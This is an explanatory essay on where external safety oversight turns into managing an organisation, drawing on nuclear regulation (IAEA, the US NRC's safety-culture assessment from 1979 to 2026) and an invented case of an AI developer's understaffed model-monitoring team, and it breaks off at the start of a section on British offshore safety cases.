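# External safety oversight and managerial control of AI developers

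## What separates assessing an organisation from managing it

In external oversight, a body outside an organisation's chain of command examines the organisation's safety. The body may be a government regulator, an auditor, an evaluator who tests a company's products and procedures, or an independent monitor who checks a company's compliance under a settlement or court order. Nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, aircraft makers and banks have worked under some form of external oversight for decades, and developers of advanced AI models are now coming under it too.

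Overseers of dangerous work inspect equipment and products, but they also look at how the organisation runs, including how many people work on safety, what earns a bonus, and what happens to an engineer who reports a fault. Managers decide these things, so an overseer with firm views on them can go from assessing a company to managing it.

Assessing an organisation means gathering evidence, comparing it with a standard and stating a conclusion, while the organisation chooses its own remedy. Managing it means making or directing its decisions about people, budgets, priorities and operations. If the overseer concludes that a practice falls short of the standard, it records a finding. The organisation then usually writes a corrective action plan, which the overseer may accept, reject or follow up.

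The best-known statement of who has which duty comes from nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards. The first of the ten principles in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) is that "the prime responsibility for safety must rest with the person or organization responsible" for the facility. The licensee, which holds the permission to operate, keeps that responsibility for the life of the plant and cannot delegate it.

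The operator has prime responsibility, but designers, manufacturers and contractors also have responsibilities under the same text. Governments must establish an independent regulator with adequate legal authority, and a plant may not start up until it has been demonstrated to the regulator's satisfaction that the proposed safety measures are adequate. The regulator can therefore veto a plant's operation from the beginning, and the IAEA treats this veto as compatible with the operator's prime responsibility.

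### Why overseers examine the organisation

In the early years, nuclear regulators concentrated mostly on physics, engineering principles and the design of safety systems, according to *The Role of the Nuclear Regulator in Promoting and Evaluating Safety Culture* (1999), a report by senior regulators for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew their attention to operator training and emergency procedures. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they also looked at the organisation as a whole, because the operators' behaviour had breached several barriers at once. Even when equipment is well designed, staff can ignore procedures, exceed operating limits and bypass safety systems.

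Engineers give a reactor several independent layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that if one layer fails the next still holds. This depends on the layers failing separately. Management that under-resources maintenance, rushes training and discourages staff from reporting bad news weakens several layers at once, and an inspector who checks one valve at a time may not notice.

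An advisory group to the IAEA introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986 to describe what had gone wrong at Chernobyl. Safety culture is the shared values and behaviour that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety against its other goals. The group's definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) is more demanding, and describes the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear plant safety issues get the attention their significance warrants. The current definition on the IAEA's website, on a page also titled *Safety Culture*, covers "protection and safety issues" generally and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

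Much of this concerns ordinary personnel matters. The 1991 report calls for enough experienced staff to do safety work without undue haste or pressure, bonuses that depend on safety performance as well as output, and discipline mild enough that nobody has a reason to hide a mistake. The Nuclear Energy Agency's list of early signs of decline includes inadequate resources for operations and maintenance, repeated deferral of needed improvements, many employee grievances, and decisions dominated by concern for production. Its signs of a weak culture include incomplete information reaching top managers, outside organisations regularly finding problems first, and managers who do not want to hear bad news.

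The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an American advocacy group, traced severe safety problems at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut and the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to workplaces that ignored or even retaliated against workers who raised concerns. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2024) concludes more broadly from operating history that the root cause of a safety incident is often a compromised safety culture, sometimes in both the operator and the regulator, rather than a technical fault or one person's mistake.

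The obvious weakness of this evidence is hindsight. Anyone who searches a plant's records after an accident will find deferred repairs and unhappy employees. The regulators' 1999 report acknowledges that the first causes are often subtle and may become recognisable only in retrospect, and that good plants sometimes show some of the same signs. It gives no count of plants that showed several signs and never had a serious problem.

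The report's argument about timing is stronger. Plants publish standard indicators such as automatic reactor shutdowns, safety system failures and collective radiation exposure. By the time these worsen, the decline is well under way, and they are too general to identify its cause. The report describes how a plant can run at high output and publish good figures for years while its backlog of corrective work grows. Eventually the staff can do no more than cope with each day's problems. Then an event that a healthy organisation would have handled easily brings on what the report calls a "virtual functional collapse". An overseer who asks about the backlog may notice the decline earlier than one who waits for the indicators to worsen.

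An overseer's finding is much easier to support when it concerns a practice (the team reviewed these reports three days late) than when it concerns a state of mind (the managers do not care). In 1991 the IAEA's advisory group started from the idea that intangible attitudes produce tangible evidence which an outsider can test. It also expected that people given a list of good practices would usually reply, "this is what we do already". The 1999 report similarly advises regulators to evaluate the outward signs of the culture and the quality of work processes, "and not the safety culture itself". It says that nobody can really measure safety culture quantitatively, and that staff surveys are useful to an operator's management but not yet appropriate for a regulator.

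### Seven steps of intervention

Overseers have no standard scale that runs from observing an organisation to giving it orders. Participants in a workshop for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Experience with Regulatory Strategies in Nuclear Power Oversight* agreed that regulators combine their strategies in different ways, and that national culture, the legal framework and the type of safety concern all affect the choice. The scale below is this reference's own, for comparing industries whose overseers use different terms.

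1. Observe: the overseer watches the work, attends meetings and reads what the organisation chooses to show.
2. Demand information: the overseer obtains records and answers that the organisation might prefer to keep.
3. State a finding: the overseer records that a practice falls short of a standard.
4. Require a remedy: the organisation must write a corrective action plan, and it decides what goes in.
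5. Accept or reject that remedy: the overseer judges whether the plan is good enough.
6. Limit or stop an activity until the organisation has met some condition.
7. Direct particular decisions, or replace the managers who make them.

The first three steps are assessing on almost any view, and the seventh is managing. People disagree about the steps in between, from requiring a plan to stopping an activity, because in those steps the organisation still makes the decision, but not freely.

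Interventions are ranked here by how far the overseer enters into the organisation's decisions, not by cost. An order to shut a plant can cost far more than an order to replace one manager, but it leaves the owner to work out how to become fit to reopen. The graduated approach in the Nuclear Energy Agency's 1999 report fits this ranking fairly well. Regulators begin by monitoring and keeping careful records. They then move to special surveillance, with focused inspections and compulsory progress reports, followed by a meeting with the operator's top management and a formal letter setting out the concerns. Enforcement comes last, and a regulator must have the authority to order a shutdown. None of these steps involves the regulator choosing the plant's managers, although the report leaves the precise form of sanctions to national law.

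### An invented case: four empty posts

Suppose an AI company has 12 posts on the team that monitors its models for dangerous behaviour during training. Four are vacant, and a large training run continues. In its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it measures and what it will do when a threshold is reached, the company promises that a person will review every serious alert within 24 hours. With eight people at work, alerts wait three days for review.

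| Step | What the overseer would say | Who then decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | "We sat with the monitoring team this week. Eight people are covering twelve posts." | The company decides everything, including whether to react. |
| 2. Demand information | "Send us the alert queue since January and every request the team's head made for more staff." | The overseer decides what it needs to see. The company still decides about staffing and the run. |
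| 3. State a finding | "Serious alerts wait three days. Your framework promises one." | The overseer decides what the finding says. The company decides what to do about it. |
| 4. Require a remedy | "Give us a written plan within 14 days for getting back to 24 hours." | The overseer decides that a plan must exist. The company decides whether to hire, transfer staff, improve its software or slow the run. |
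| 5. Accept or reject | "We reject the plan. The two engineers you would transfer have never reviewed an alert." | The overseer decides whether the plan suffices. The company decides what to offer next. |
| 6. Limit or stop | "Pause the run until you have reviewed alerts within 24 hours for two weeks." | The overseer decides whether the run continues. The company decides how to meet the condition. |
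| 7. Direct | "Hire these four people by the first of the month, and replace the head of the team." | The overseer decides. The company carries out the decision. |

In the finding, the vacancies only explain the shortfall. The standard concerns alerts, and eight people with better software might meet it. If the framework had promised 12 reviewers, the vacancies would be the shortfall, and the overseer could record it without judging workloads. Part of the dispute over staffing is therefore about who writes the standard. Whoever puts the number 12 into a binding rule makes a staffing decision in advance, and the inspector who later applies the rule only has to count the reviewers.

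Rejecting a corrective action plan is the hardest step to classify as assessment or management, because an overseer doing either would describe it as reviewing the plan. An overseer that rejects a plan because its two engineers are untrained has given a reason, and the company can respond by training them, finding others or recruiting. But if the overseer also rejects a second and third plan, and informally lets the company know that one with 12 people would pass, it has set the headcount without ordering anything.

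### Three tests for the line

Since the label on a step can mislead, it helps to ask three questions about what the overseer actually did.

An overseer is assessing a company rather than managing it if the company can choose among several ways to respond to a finding. The three rejected plans fail this test because the overseer would have accepted only one answer. A pause with a clear condition passes with respect to the monitoring team, though the company has lost the decision about the run itself.

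When an overseer chooses a company's staff, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for the result. Suppose the company hires the four people the overseer named, and a month later the team misses a serious alert. The company will say that it did as it was told. The law may still hold the company responsible, but that is hardly better, since the company would then be answering for a choice it did not make.

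An assessor cannot fairly judge work that it designed, advised on or decided. Auditors call this the self-review threat. An overseer that drew up a developer's new alert rota in March is in a poor position to report in June that the rota does not work.

The tests can give different results. Suppose an evaluator with no legal powers suggests a new rota over lunch. The company is free to refuse and remains fully answerable, so the evaluator has neither made the decision nor taken responsibility for it. But if the same evaluator later assesses the rota, the arrangement fails the third test, because the evaluator is judging their own advice. This happens low on the scale, well before anyone has issued an order. Formal power is a poor guide to this risk. A regulator that can close a plant may find it easier to avoid assessing its own advice than a friendly adviser who works in the building.

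### Reasons for keeping the line

The first reason for an overseer to show restraint is to keep responsibility undivided. When two bodies share a decision, each can assume that the other has checked it. In its 1991 report, the IAEA tells managers to review the definitions of everyone's duties so that nothing is missed between two people and no problems of shared responsibility arise. That advice concerns staff inside an organisation, but the same reasoning applies to an overseer that takes up part of a manager's job. The Nuclear Energy Agency says that regulators should never do anything that diminishes the operator's responsibility for safety or interferes with it. This is too strong if taken literally, since any veto interferes a little, but it makes more sense as a warning against an operator who stops thinking about safety because the regulator is doing it.

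A company also usually knows its own work better than an overseer does. The head of the monitoring team knows which of the eight reviewers are close to leaving and which alerts are noise, while an overseer sees only a sample. The 1999 report warns that if a regulator steps in too early, the operator may dispute the nature and extent of the problem, or the regulator may pre-empt improvements that the operator was about to make. The IAEA asks regulators for requirements that are clear but not so prescriptive that they set undue constraints. But the company's knowledge is a reason for restraint only if it reaches the people who decide. Overseers worry most about companies whose top managers receive incomplete information, and in those companies a visiting inspector who has read the alert queue may know more about the problem than the chief executive.

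One reason to separate assessment from management is to protect the overseer's independence. The IAEA requires a regulator to be effectively independent of the licensee and free from undue pressure, even where the licensee is a branch of government. An overseer that has picked the managers has a stake in their success, and can judge their first bad quarter generously without being corrupt.

Legal liability is another, less certain reason for an overseer to avoid directing a company's decisions. If it directs one, people injured as a result have a reason to sue it, and the company can raise a defence it would not otherwise have had. Whether the lawsuit or the defence would succeed depends on the country, the statute and the contract, and many public bodies have some protection from such claims. The possibility of being sued can still make a private evaluator careful to phrase everything as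 an observation.

### Reasons for crossing it

Repeated failure is the most common ground for an overseer to intervene in how a company fixes its problems. A company's right to choose its own remedies is worth protecting while those remedies work. In the 1999 report, regulators from several countries write that, in their experience, declining performance is "rarely self-correcting without sustained outside intervention". They expect outside influence to promote changes, including changes to an operator's organisational structure and personnel. This is surprisingly far-reaching for a report that also forbids any interference with the operator's responsibility. The two passages are consistent if "promote" means pressing the operator until it makes the changes itself, which roughly corresponds to steps 4 and 5. The claim that intervention is needed rests on professional judgement, without figures,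 and regulators are not neutral about the need for regulation. Still, an overseer that records the same finding for the third time has evidence that the company's plans are not working, and a fourth plan from the same managers deserves less trust than the first did.

Irreversible harm is a different reason to intervene, because the cycle of finding, plan and follow-up takes time. In the nuclear case, the special surveillance alone runs for several months before the regulator escalates. That is tolerable when the likely result of waiting is a bad inspection report. In the invented case, the training run might end before the 14 days allowed for the plan are up, and anything found in the unread alerts would come too late to affect it. This supports quick action, but mostly at step 6, because a pause removes the urgency and leaves the company to repair its own team. Direct control is easier to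 justify where stopping is itself dangerous, or where the harm will continue after the activity stops.

Finally, companies will adopt some remedies only if the overseer insists. The four reviewers cost money and may slow the run, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A rival that leaves its own reviewer posts empty gains time. The 1999 report describes the same pressure among electricity producers, whom competition was pushing to look for every way to cut production costs. A manager who fully agrees with the finding may still not dare to act on it alone, so an overseer's insistence can be welcome inside the company. This does not mean the overseer must direct the company's decisions, because a rule that binds all competitors would deal with the pressure and leave each of them to run its own team. The argument for direction is strongest when no such rule exists and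 none is likely to arrive in time.

An overseer that starts making management decisions also has to return to assessment. *Regulatory Response Strategies for Safety Culture Problems*, the sequel that the Nuclear Energy Agency published in 2000, covers both intervention and the return to normal surveillance afterwards. The return is especially awkward after step 7. Suppose the overseer has filled the four posts and the team now reviews alerts within a day. This shows that a full team can do the work, but not that the company would keep it full once the overseer stopped insisting. The overseer can find that out only by handing the staffing decision back while the next training run is under way.

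## How American nuclear regulators came to assess safety culture, 1979 to 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear plants. A small group of commissioners sets its policy, and a permanent staff under an executive director inspects the plants. The agency has long accepted that bad management makes plants dangerous, but it has been much less willing to let its inspectors judge managers directly.

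In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own investigators concluded that the principal deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems" (quoted in Morrow, Koves and Barnes, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, 2014).

After the accident, the NRC extended its resident inspector programme, begun shortly before, to every operating plant. Resident inspectors work full time from an office at the plant, so they see the night shift and the maintenance backlog as well as the paperwork that managers prepare for visitors. The NRC also introduced a broad periodic appraisal, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. NRC staff wanted it to identify unacceptable performance, improve both the plants and the agency's inspections,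 show where to send inspectors, and make the regional offices more consistent with each other.

The power companies also reacted, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. This private body sends teams of experienced nuclear staff, some from other companies' plants, to evaluate each member. INPO cannot close a plant, and it does not publish its evaluations. Its teams can tell a chief executive privately that a site's leadership is weak, which is harder for a federal agency that writes for the public record. Mirela Gavrilas, the NRC's executive director, notes in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) that NRC inspectors review INPO's assessments under an agreement between the two bodies. The regulator could therefore learn what INPO's teams thought of a plant's managers without having to judge them itself.

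In 1989 the NRC published a policy statement on conduct in control rooms, the first of two on safety culture at nuclear plants. In the second, it said it expected workers to be able to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, as the agency recounts in *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. INSAG-4, a 1991 report by the IAEA's advisory group, gave regulators a shared definition of safety culture. It did not settle what a national regulator could lawfully conclude from an inspection, or what the regulator could do about its findings.

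### Five options for judging managers

In the late 1990s two outside reviewers pressed the NRC to look at management more systematically. Arthur Andersen, a consulting firm, recommended in December 1996 that the agency continually assess leading indicators such as the effectiveness of management. In May 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no effective process for ensuring that plants kept competent managers. It recommended that the NRC make assessing managers a mandatory part of inspection.

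The staff replied that they already drew conclusions about managers from ordinary inspection results. L. Joseph Callan, then executive director, set out five options in *Proposed Options for Assessing the Performance and Competency of Licensee Management* (1998). The last two columns of the table below give the staff's ratings.

| Option | What inspectors would do | New regulation? | Early warning of decline | Chance of success |
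|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect the plant and draw no conclusions about its managers | No | Not applicable | High |
| 2 | Infer how managers perform from ordinary inspection results | No | Low | High |
| 3 | Carry out targeted inspections for signs of how managers perform | No | Medium | High |
| 4 | Assess attributes such as safety culture and communication directly, and enforce standards for them | Yes | High | Medium |
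| 5 | Assess the managers' own knowledge and skills, and perhaps license them individually | Yes | Unknown | Low |

For the second option, the staff had reviewed inspection records from eight nuclear facilities and concluded that the records allowed some inferences about management. But they did not expect such inferences to give advance warning of a decline or to amount to a comprehensive assessment. Experts at an NRC workshop in August 1997 had agreed that management and organisation influence how people and hardware perform.

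On 29 June 1998 the Commission chose a reduced version of option 2, a decision its secretary, John Hoyle, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (1998). Staff could still infer management performance from inspections, routine assessments and event follow-up, but they could not use those inferences as an input to leading indicators. They also had to stop spending money on a systematic method of inferring management performance, so inspectors continued to rely on informal judgement.

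The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998) shows that the commissioners initially disagreed. Commissioner Diaz preferred option 1, which would have ended the inferences. Chairman Jackson wanted better guidance for inspectors and a report on whether anyone could identify direct indicators of things like safety culture. Commissioners Dicus and McGaffigan took a middle position, which all four eventually accepted.

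Hoyle's memorandum gives no reasons for the decision, but Callan's paper, which the commissioners had before them, contains several. Options 4 and 5 would have departed significantly from the way the NRC used its legal authority, and its lawyers warned of significant legal issues. The staff were unsure they could develop a defensible technical basis for the new rules. They estimated that the rule and guidance for option 4 would take four staff-years and $2 million, and that training inspectors would take another ten staff-years. The inspectors would then have less time for the plants themselves. The Commission chose an approach that was cheap and legally safe, but that its staff had rated low for early warning.

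The agency was moving away from broad judgements generally. In 2000 it replaced the appraisal system it had created after Three Mile Island with the Reactor Oversight Process, which relies on inspection findings and numerical indicators. The old system had drawn complaints that it was inconsistent and overly subjective, as Weaver recalls in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. The new process kept three "cross-cutting areas" for recording causes that might affect a whole plant: human performance, the identification and resolution of problems, and a work environment in which people feel free to raise concerns.

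### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut for routine maintenance in February 2002. A month later, inspectors found that leaking boric acid had eaten almost through a six-inch steel cap on the reactor vessel, according to CBS News, and the plant stayed shut for more than two years. The leak had gone unchecked for more than four years. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported that an NRC task force blamed the agency, the plant and the industry for failing to follow up relevant operating experience. The task force also concluded that the plant had not given safety issues appropriate attention.

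The case exposed a weakness in the choice of 1998. An inspector can infer poor management from poor performance only if the poor performance is visible. In a letter to GAO of 5 May 2004, the NRC insisted that it had to rely heavily on licensees for complete and accurate information, and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had supplied information inconsistent with what the task force later found. In 2001 the agency had drafted an order to shut the plant, but it decided not to issue the order and let the reactor run into the following February. GAO's consultants objected that the NRC's risk estimate ignored corrosion of the vessel head. The NRC replied that any risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the licensee, and that its staff had believed workers had tried to clean the head during earlier shutdowns. A plant that does not deal with its problems may not report them properly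 either, which would leave the regulator with the least reliable evidence about the plants that most need oversight.

A direct assessment of culture would not necessarily have caught the corrosion. Inspectors could have followed up the physical evidence through ordinary inspections. An NRC supervisor responsible for inspections during the 2000 refuelling told the agency that he had not known workers had found boric acid on the vessel head. Someone needed to report that finding to him, but its importance was clear without a theory of organisational culture. The task force thought that, with accurate information in the autumn of 2001, the corrosion might have been discovered a few months earlier.

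GAO nevertheless recommended in 2004 that the NRC develop a method for assessing safety culture, using patterns in licensees' performance and information about their organisation and processes. The NRC refused in a letter of May 2004, giving the reasons that the 1998 memorandum had left out. It said that evaluations of culture were subjective, and that direct involvement with culture, organisational structure and processes "crosses over to a management function". It also said that it did not assess the competence of managers or the best structure for a company, and had no plans to start.

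But the NRC had just spent months on these subjects at Davis-Besse. Before the restart, its inspectors examined how the plant's owner was correcting failures of management and human performance, and reviewed the owner's tools for monitoring safety culture, as the NRC told the company in February 2004. The inspectors criticised managers for not always anticipating how their comments would affect staff, and for dealing ineffectively with concerns about working hours. The agency's oversight panel closed the corresponding item on its restart checklist only after these inspections, according to an NRC letter of 31 March.

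The refusal in May was consistent with the inspections in March. The letter ruled out direct evaluations of culture as a *routine* part of oversight, and Davis-Besse was not a routine case. The NRC was prepared to assess a company's culture directly once the company had failed badly enough, and its later rules made this practice systematic.

### From an inspection finding to a culture assessment

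In August 2004 the Commission again rejected both a regulation on safety culture and regular inspections of it, and told the staff to build on the cross-cutting areas instead. Inspectors were to rely on their own observations and more objective findings, not on surveys of plant employees. The changes took effect in 2006. An internal team later reviewed them in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (2023), submitted by NRC branch chief Philip McKenna.

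Suppose an inspector sees a maintenance worker doing a job without an approved work order, an example from Morrow and colleagues. If the lapse is serious enough, the inspector records a finding, and the NRC rates its safety significance by colour. Green means very low, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. The inspector also considers what contributed most to the lapse. If it was poor control of work across the plant, the inspector attaches a "cross-cutting aspect" from a list of causes to the finding. By 2025 the list had 23 entries, of which 14 concerned human performance, six the handling of problems and three the freedom to raise concerns. According to the NRC, one entry, H.9, applies when an organisation has failed to provide training.

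One such label has little effect, as the staff look for repetition. Under the rules in force in 2011, four or more findings with the same aspect in 12 months made a "cross-cutting theme". If the staff also doubted the scope or progress of the plant's efforts to address the theme, they declared a "substantive cross-cutting issue". In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold for a theme from four findings to six and allowed a theme to arise from a whole cross-cutting area as well as a single aspect. It also required a theme to persist for three consecutive assessment periods before it could become an issue. In its guidance, the NRC tells inspectors to consider checking more of a plant's past violations once a theme exists, to see whether the plant's corrective actions address safety culture.

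A culture assessment also depends on the plant's column in the NRC's Action Matrix. The NRC assigns the column according to the colours of the plant's findings and performance indicators. Between 2015 and the end of 2025, the columns worked roughly as follows.

| Column | How a plant gets there | What happens about safety culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than green | Inspectors label findings and look for themes |
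| 2 | One or two whites in a performance area | The plant confirms that it has considered weaknesses in its culture |
| 3 | Three whites or one yellow in a performance area | The NRC decides whether it needs to evaluate the culture specifically |
| 4 | Several yellows or one red | The plant commissions an independent assessment, and the NRC evaluates it and carries out its own |

A fifth column covers unacceptable performance. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *NRC Plans Increased Focus on Reactor Safety Culture* (2023) that an independent assessment is also required in Column 3, but according to the NRC's own review, this is decided case by case.

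For plants in Column 4, inspectors follow the NRC's Inspection Procedure 95003 (June 2022 version). They must first determine whether the plant can acceptably continue to operate. They evaluate the safety culture assessment that the owner obtained from a third party, then plan and perform their own. In their own assessment, they follow NRC guidance and examine how far the plant's policies, programmes and processes ensure that safety problems get the attention they deserve. For example, a corrective action programme that gives important repairs low priority is evidence about the culture, regardless of what managers say in interviews.

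The owner still chooses the remedy. McKenna's team describes one licensee that, after NRC inspectors raised concerns, looked for common causes among all the cultural weaknesses identified in its earlier investigations. This is close to step 4 on the scale of intervention, although the NRC requires an assessment as well as a plan.

The review found this part of the system highly effective. The system was weaker at the earlier stages, Columns 1 and 2, where the labels helped staff identify possible problems but the agency sometimes struggled to persuade owners to act before performance got worse. The team also found that the 2015 changes had opened a gap. Two white findings had previously put a plant in Column 3 and brought an independent review of its culture, but now it took three. Some staff and managers disagreed that this was a gap, because the Commission had tied the culture review to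 the column and not to a number of findings. The result is disappointing, since early action was one of the programme's stated objectives in 2006, but the staff's 1998 ratings gave reason to expect it from a method based on inference.

The team proposed several remedies, including a culture assessment every two or three years that would take about 60 to 80 inspection hours. The assessment was close to the option the Commission had rejected in 2004. Senior regional managers suggested an alternative that needed fewer resources, in which NRC managers would raise cultural concerns with plant owners after each quarterly review.

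### The policy statement of 2011

The NRC issued its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* in June 2011. It covers everyone who performs or oversees regulated activities, including those outside power plants. The NRC defines nuclear safety culture as "the core values and behaviors" that result when leaders and individuals collectively commit to putting safety above competing goals, in order to protect people and the environment.

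The statement lists nine traits of a positive culture, which The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, named at the time:

- leadership safety values and actions
- problem identification and resolution
- personal accountability
- work processes
- continuous learning
- an environment for raising concerns
- effective safety communication
- a respectful work environment
- a questioning attitude

When the NRC published its safety culture statement, it said the statement was not a regulation and imposed no requirements. In a later brochure, it told licensees that it did not monitor the traits or follow trends in them. It said it would track whether licensees met their requirements and commitments, and that poor results might indicate a cultural problem.

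A binding rule would have raised the difficulties of 1998 again. The agency describes the traits as patterns of "thinking, feeling, and behaving", and to prove a violation an inspector would have to show more than an unpleasant atmosphere. Existing rules already cover some of the behaviour behind the traits. For example, the NRC can enforce its employee protection regulations against a company without deciding whether its workplace is respectful. The statement sets expectations beyond what the law requires and leaves each company to decide how to meet them.

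In *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014), Dave Lochbaum, who directed the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that the NRC was now on record that positive safety cultures were "swell" but had taken no steps to require them. He is right about the statement but less fair to the oversight system as a whole. As Morgan Lewis explains, a plant in Column 4 cannot return to lighter oversight until it has had an independent culture assessment and a confirming NRC inspection.

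### Survey scores and plant performance

A regulator that draws conclusions about safety culture benefits from knowing whether it can be measured and whether it is related to safety. A research review published by the NRC had found a widespread belief that the two were related, but more evidence from chemical plants than from nuclear ones, and no agreed set of reliable indicators. Morrow and colleagues, two of whom worked for the NRC and one for INPO, had unusually good data for testing the relationship.

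Between June and August 2010, a survey went to 6,333 randomly selected workers, and 2,876 of them, an average of 46 per site, gave usable answers. They worked at 63 sites, 97 percent of those operating in the United States. The final version had 60 statements, such as whether nuclear safety took priority over production, which workers rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers grouped the statements into nine factors, averaged the answers for each site, and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance in the same year and the next.

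The table gives the correlations between a site's overall survey score and eight of the measures. A negative figure means that sites with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Findings with a cross-cutting aspect | −0.39* | −0.20 |
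| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of human errors | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Industrial accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The correlations were moderate, and the researchers calculate that culture, as the survey measured it, accounts for 7 to 21 percent of the variation in most measures. People at the same site also tended to give similar answers, which suggests that the survey reflected something they shared.

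The researchers say the study cannot show that a good culture causes good performance. They had one survey, and a correlation is compatible with other explanations. Two recent emergency shutdowns, for example, may make workers think less of their managers and their training. Sites with better scores for training quality had markedly fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2010, with a correlation of −0.46, but the correlation for 2011 was only −0.09. Money could also affect both culture and performance, since a company with plenty of it can maintain its equipment and keep its staff content.

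Some of the measures also depend partly on opinion. NRC inspectors decide which findings get a cross-cutting aspect, and many allegations come from the same workforce that filled in the survey. The correlations with shutdowns and chemical impurities are more persuasive because those measures depend less on opinion.

Personal responsibility for safety, one of the nine factors, was nearly useless as a measure. Workers rated themselves 6.54 out of 7 on average, and their scores had little connection with most of the performance measures. People evidently find it easier to criticise their plant than themselves, which is a practical reason to ask about management's conduct rather than respondents' own attitudes.

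A survey can distinguish some plants from others, but a regulator needs to know when a culture is bad enough to require action. Morrow and colleagues report that there is no established threshold between healthy and unhealthy cultures, and that plants with quite different cultures may be equally safe. A regulator that invented a passing score would also give managers a reason to coach their staff on the answers. The study supports using surveys as one source of evidence, alongside maintenance records and inspectors' observations.

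### The complaint that culture findings are subjective

The NRC told GAO in 2004 that evaluations of culture were subjective. Critics have since made a similar complaint about the NRC's own labels. Most events have several causes, so an inspector often has several plausible aspects to choose from. Gavrilas reports that the agency and the plants put more effort into choosing the right aspect as a plant approaches the threshold for a theme. Some stakeholders wanted the NRC to abolish the programme because the companies already monitored their own culture. Some inspectors thought the programme was ineffective because the thresholds were too high.

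The agency originally tied every judgement about culture to something concrete. An inspector cannot record a cross-cutting aspect without a finding, and the finding must rest on a deficiency that the plant can examine and dispute. A theme requires repeated aspects, which gives some protection against a single doubtful label. These rules are a reasonable answer to the charge that inspectors are simply giving their impressions of managers, but they do not address how inspectors choose among causes, which may be the most subjective part of the judgement.

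In 2025 the staff proposed to cut the 23 labels to three, one for each cross-cutting area. Inspectors will agree more often with fewer options, but their labels will give the plant less information, because "human performance" covers everything from training to work planning. Gavrilas acknowledges that owners may have to spend more on finding the cause themselves.

Gavrilas defended keeping the programme with evidence from the 2023 review. Plants that reached the threshold for a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of Column 1 within a year, or nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have been the first stage of an accident. This is the best evidence that the labels have some predictive value, but it does not isolate the effect of culture. A plant reaches the threshold by accumulating findings, and a plant with many findings of any kind is probably more likely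 to have trouble the following year.

It is equally hard to tell whether the 2015 thresholds were right. From then until the 2025 review, plants reached the threshold for a theme 18 times, and the NRC declared only two cross-cutting issues. Under the older criteria there would have been 89 themes, about half lasting a single assessment period. The staff concluded that plants were correcting problems without intervention. But thresholds set too high would also produce few themes and hardly any issues.

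### Lighter oversight in 2025 and 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 pushed the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. On 26 January 2026 the Commission approved the three broad labels, as its secretary, Carrie Safford, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (2026). It also decided that a plant would no longer move to Column 3 by accumulating white findings. The staff had warned that a plant with several white findings would then miss the inspection in which the NRC determines whether safety culture contributed to its problems, although inspectors could use another procedure to check whether employees feel free to raise concerns. The immediate effect is likely to be small, since no plant had reached Column 3 that way since 2015.

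In March the NRC approved broader cuts, which would reduce annual hours of direct inspection by 38 percent but keep at least two resident inspectors at every plant, according to Nuclear News in *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the changes reflected the industry's high level of safety performance. The latest annual results lend some support to his claim. Of 95 reactors, 90 were in the top category for 2025 and the other five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International in *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. None was in Column 4, where the NRC must assess safety culture itself.

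Since 18 May 2026, not every performance deficiency becomes an inspection finding, as Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency expects inspectors to record fewer findings of very low significance. The NRC staff stressed that plants must still correct any violation inspectors identify. But inspectors attach their labels to findings, including minor ones, and the early warning depends on counting those labels. In January, the Commission told the staff to reconsider the thresholds for a theme or propose another objective way of identifying one. If the staff keep the old thresholds, a plant could stop showing a theme because inspectors are recording fewer findings, even though its culture has not improved.

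## Staffing and organisational change under British safety licences and safety cases, 1988 onward

On 6 July 1988 a gas leak on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, led to explosions and fires that killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The platform had a permit system to prevent this kind of mistake. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that workers had often not followed the system and that government inspectors had examined the platform too superficially to notice.

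Cullen's 1990 report changed how Britain regulated the offshore industry. Until then the rules had prescribed much of the equipment in detail, and an operator could comply without working out how its own platform might fail. Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that its activity is acceptably safe. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator could not run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

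### How a safety case works

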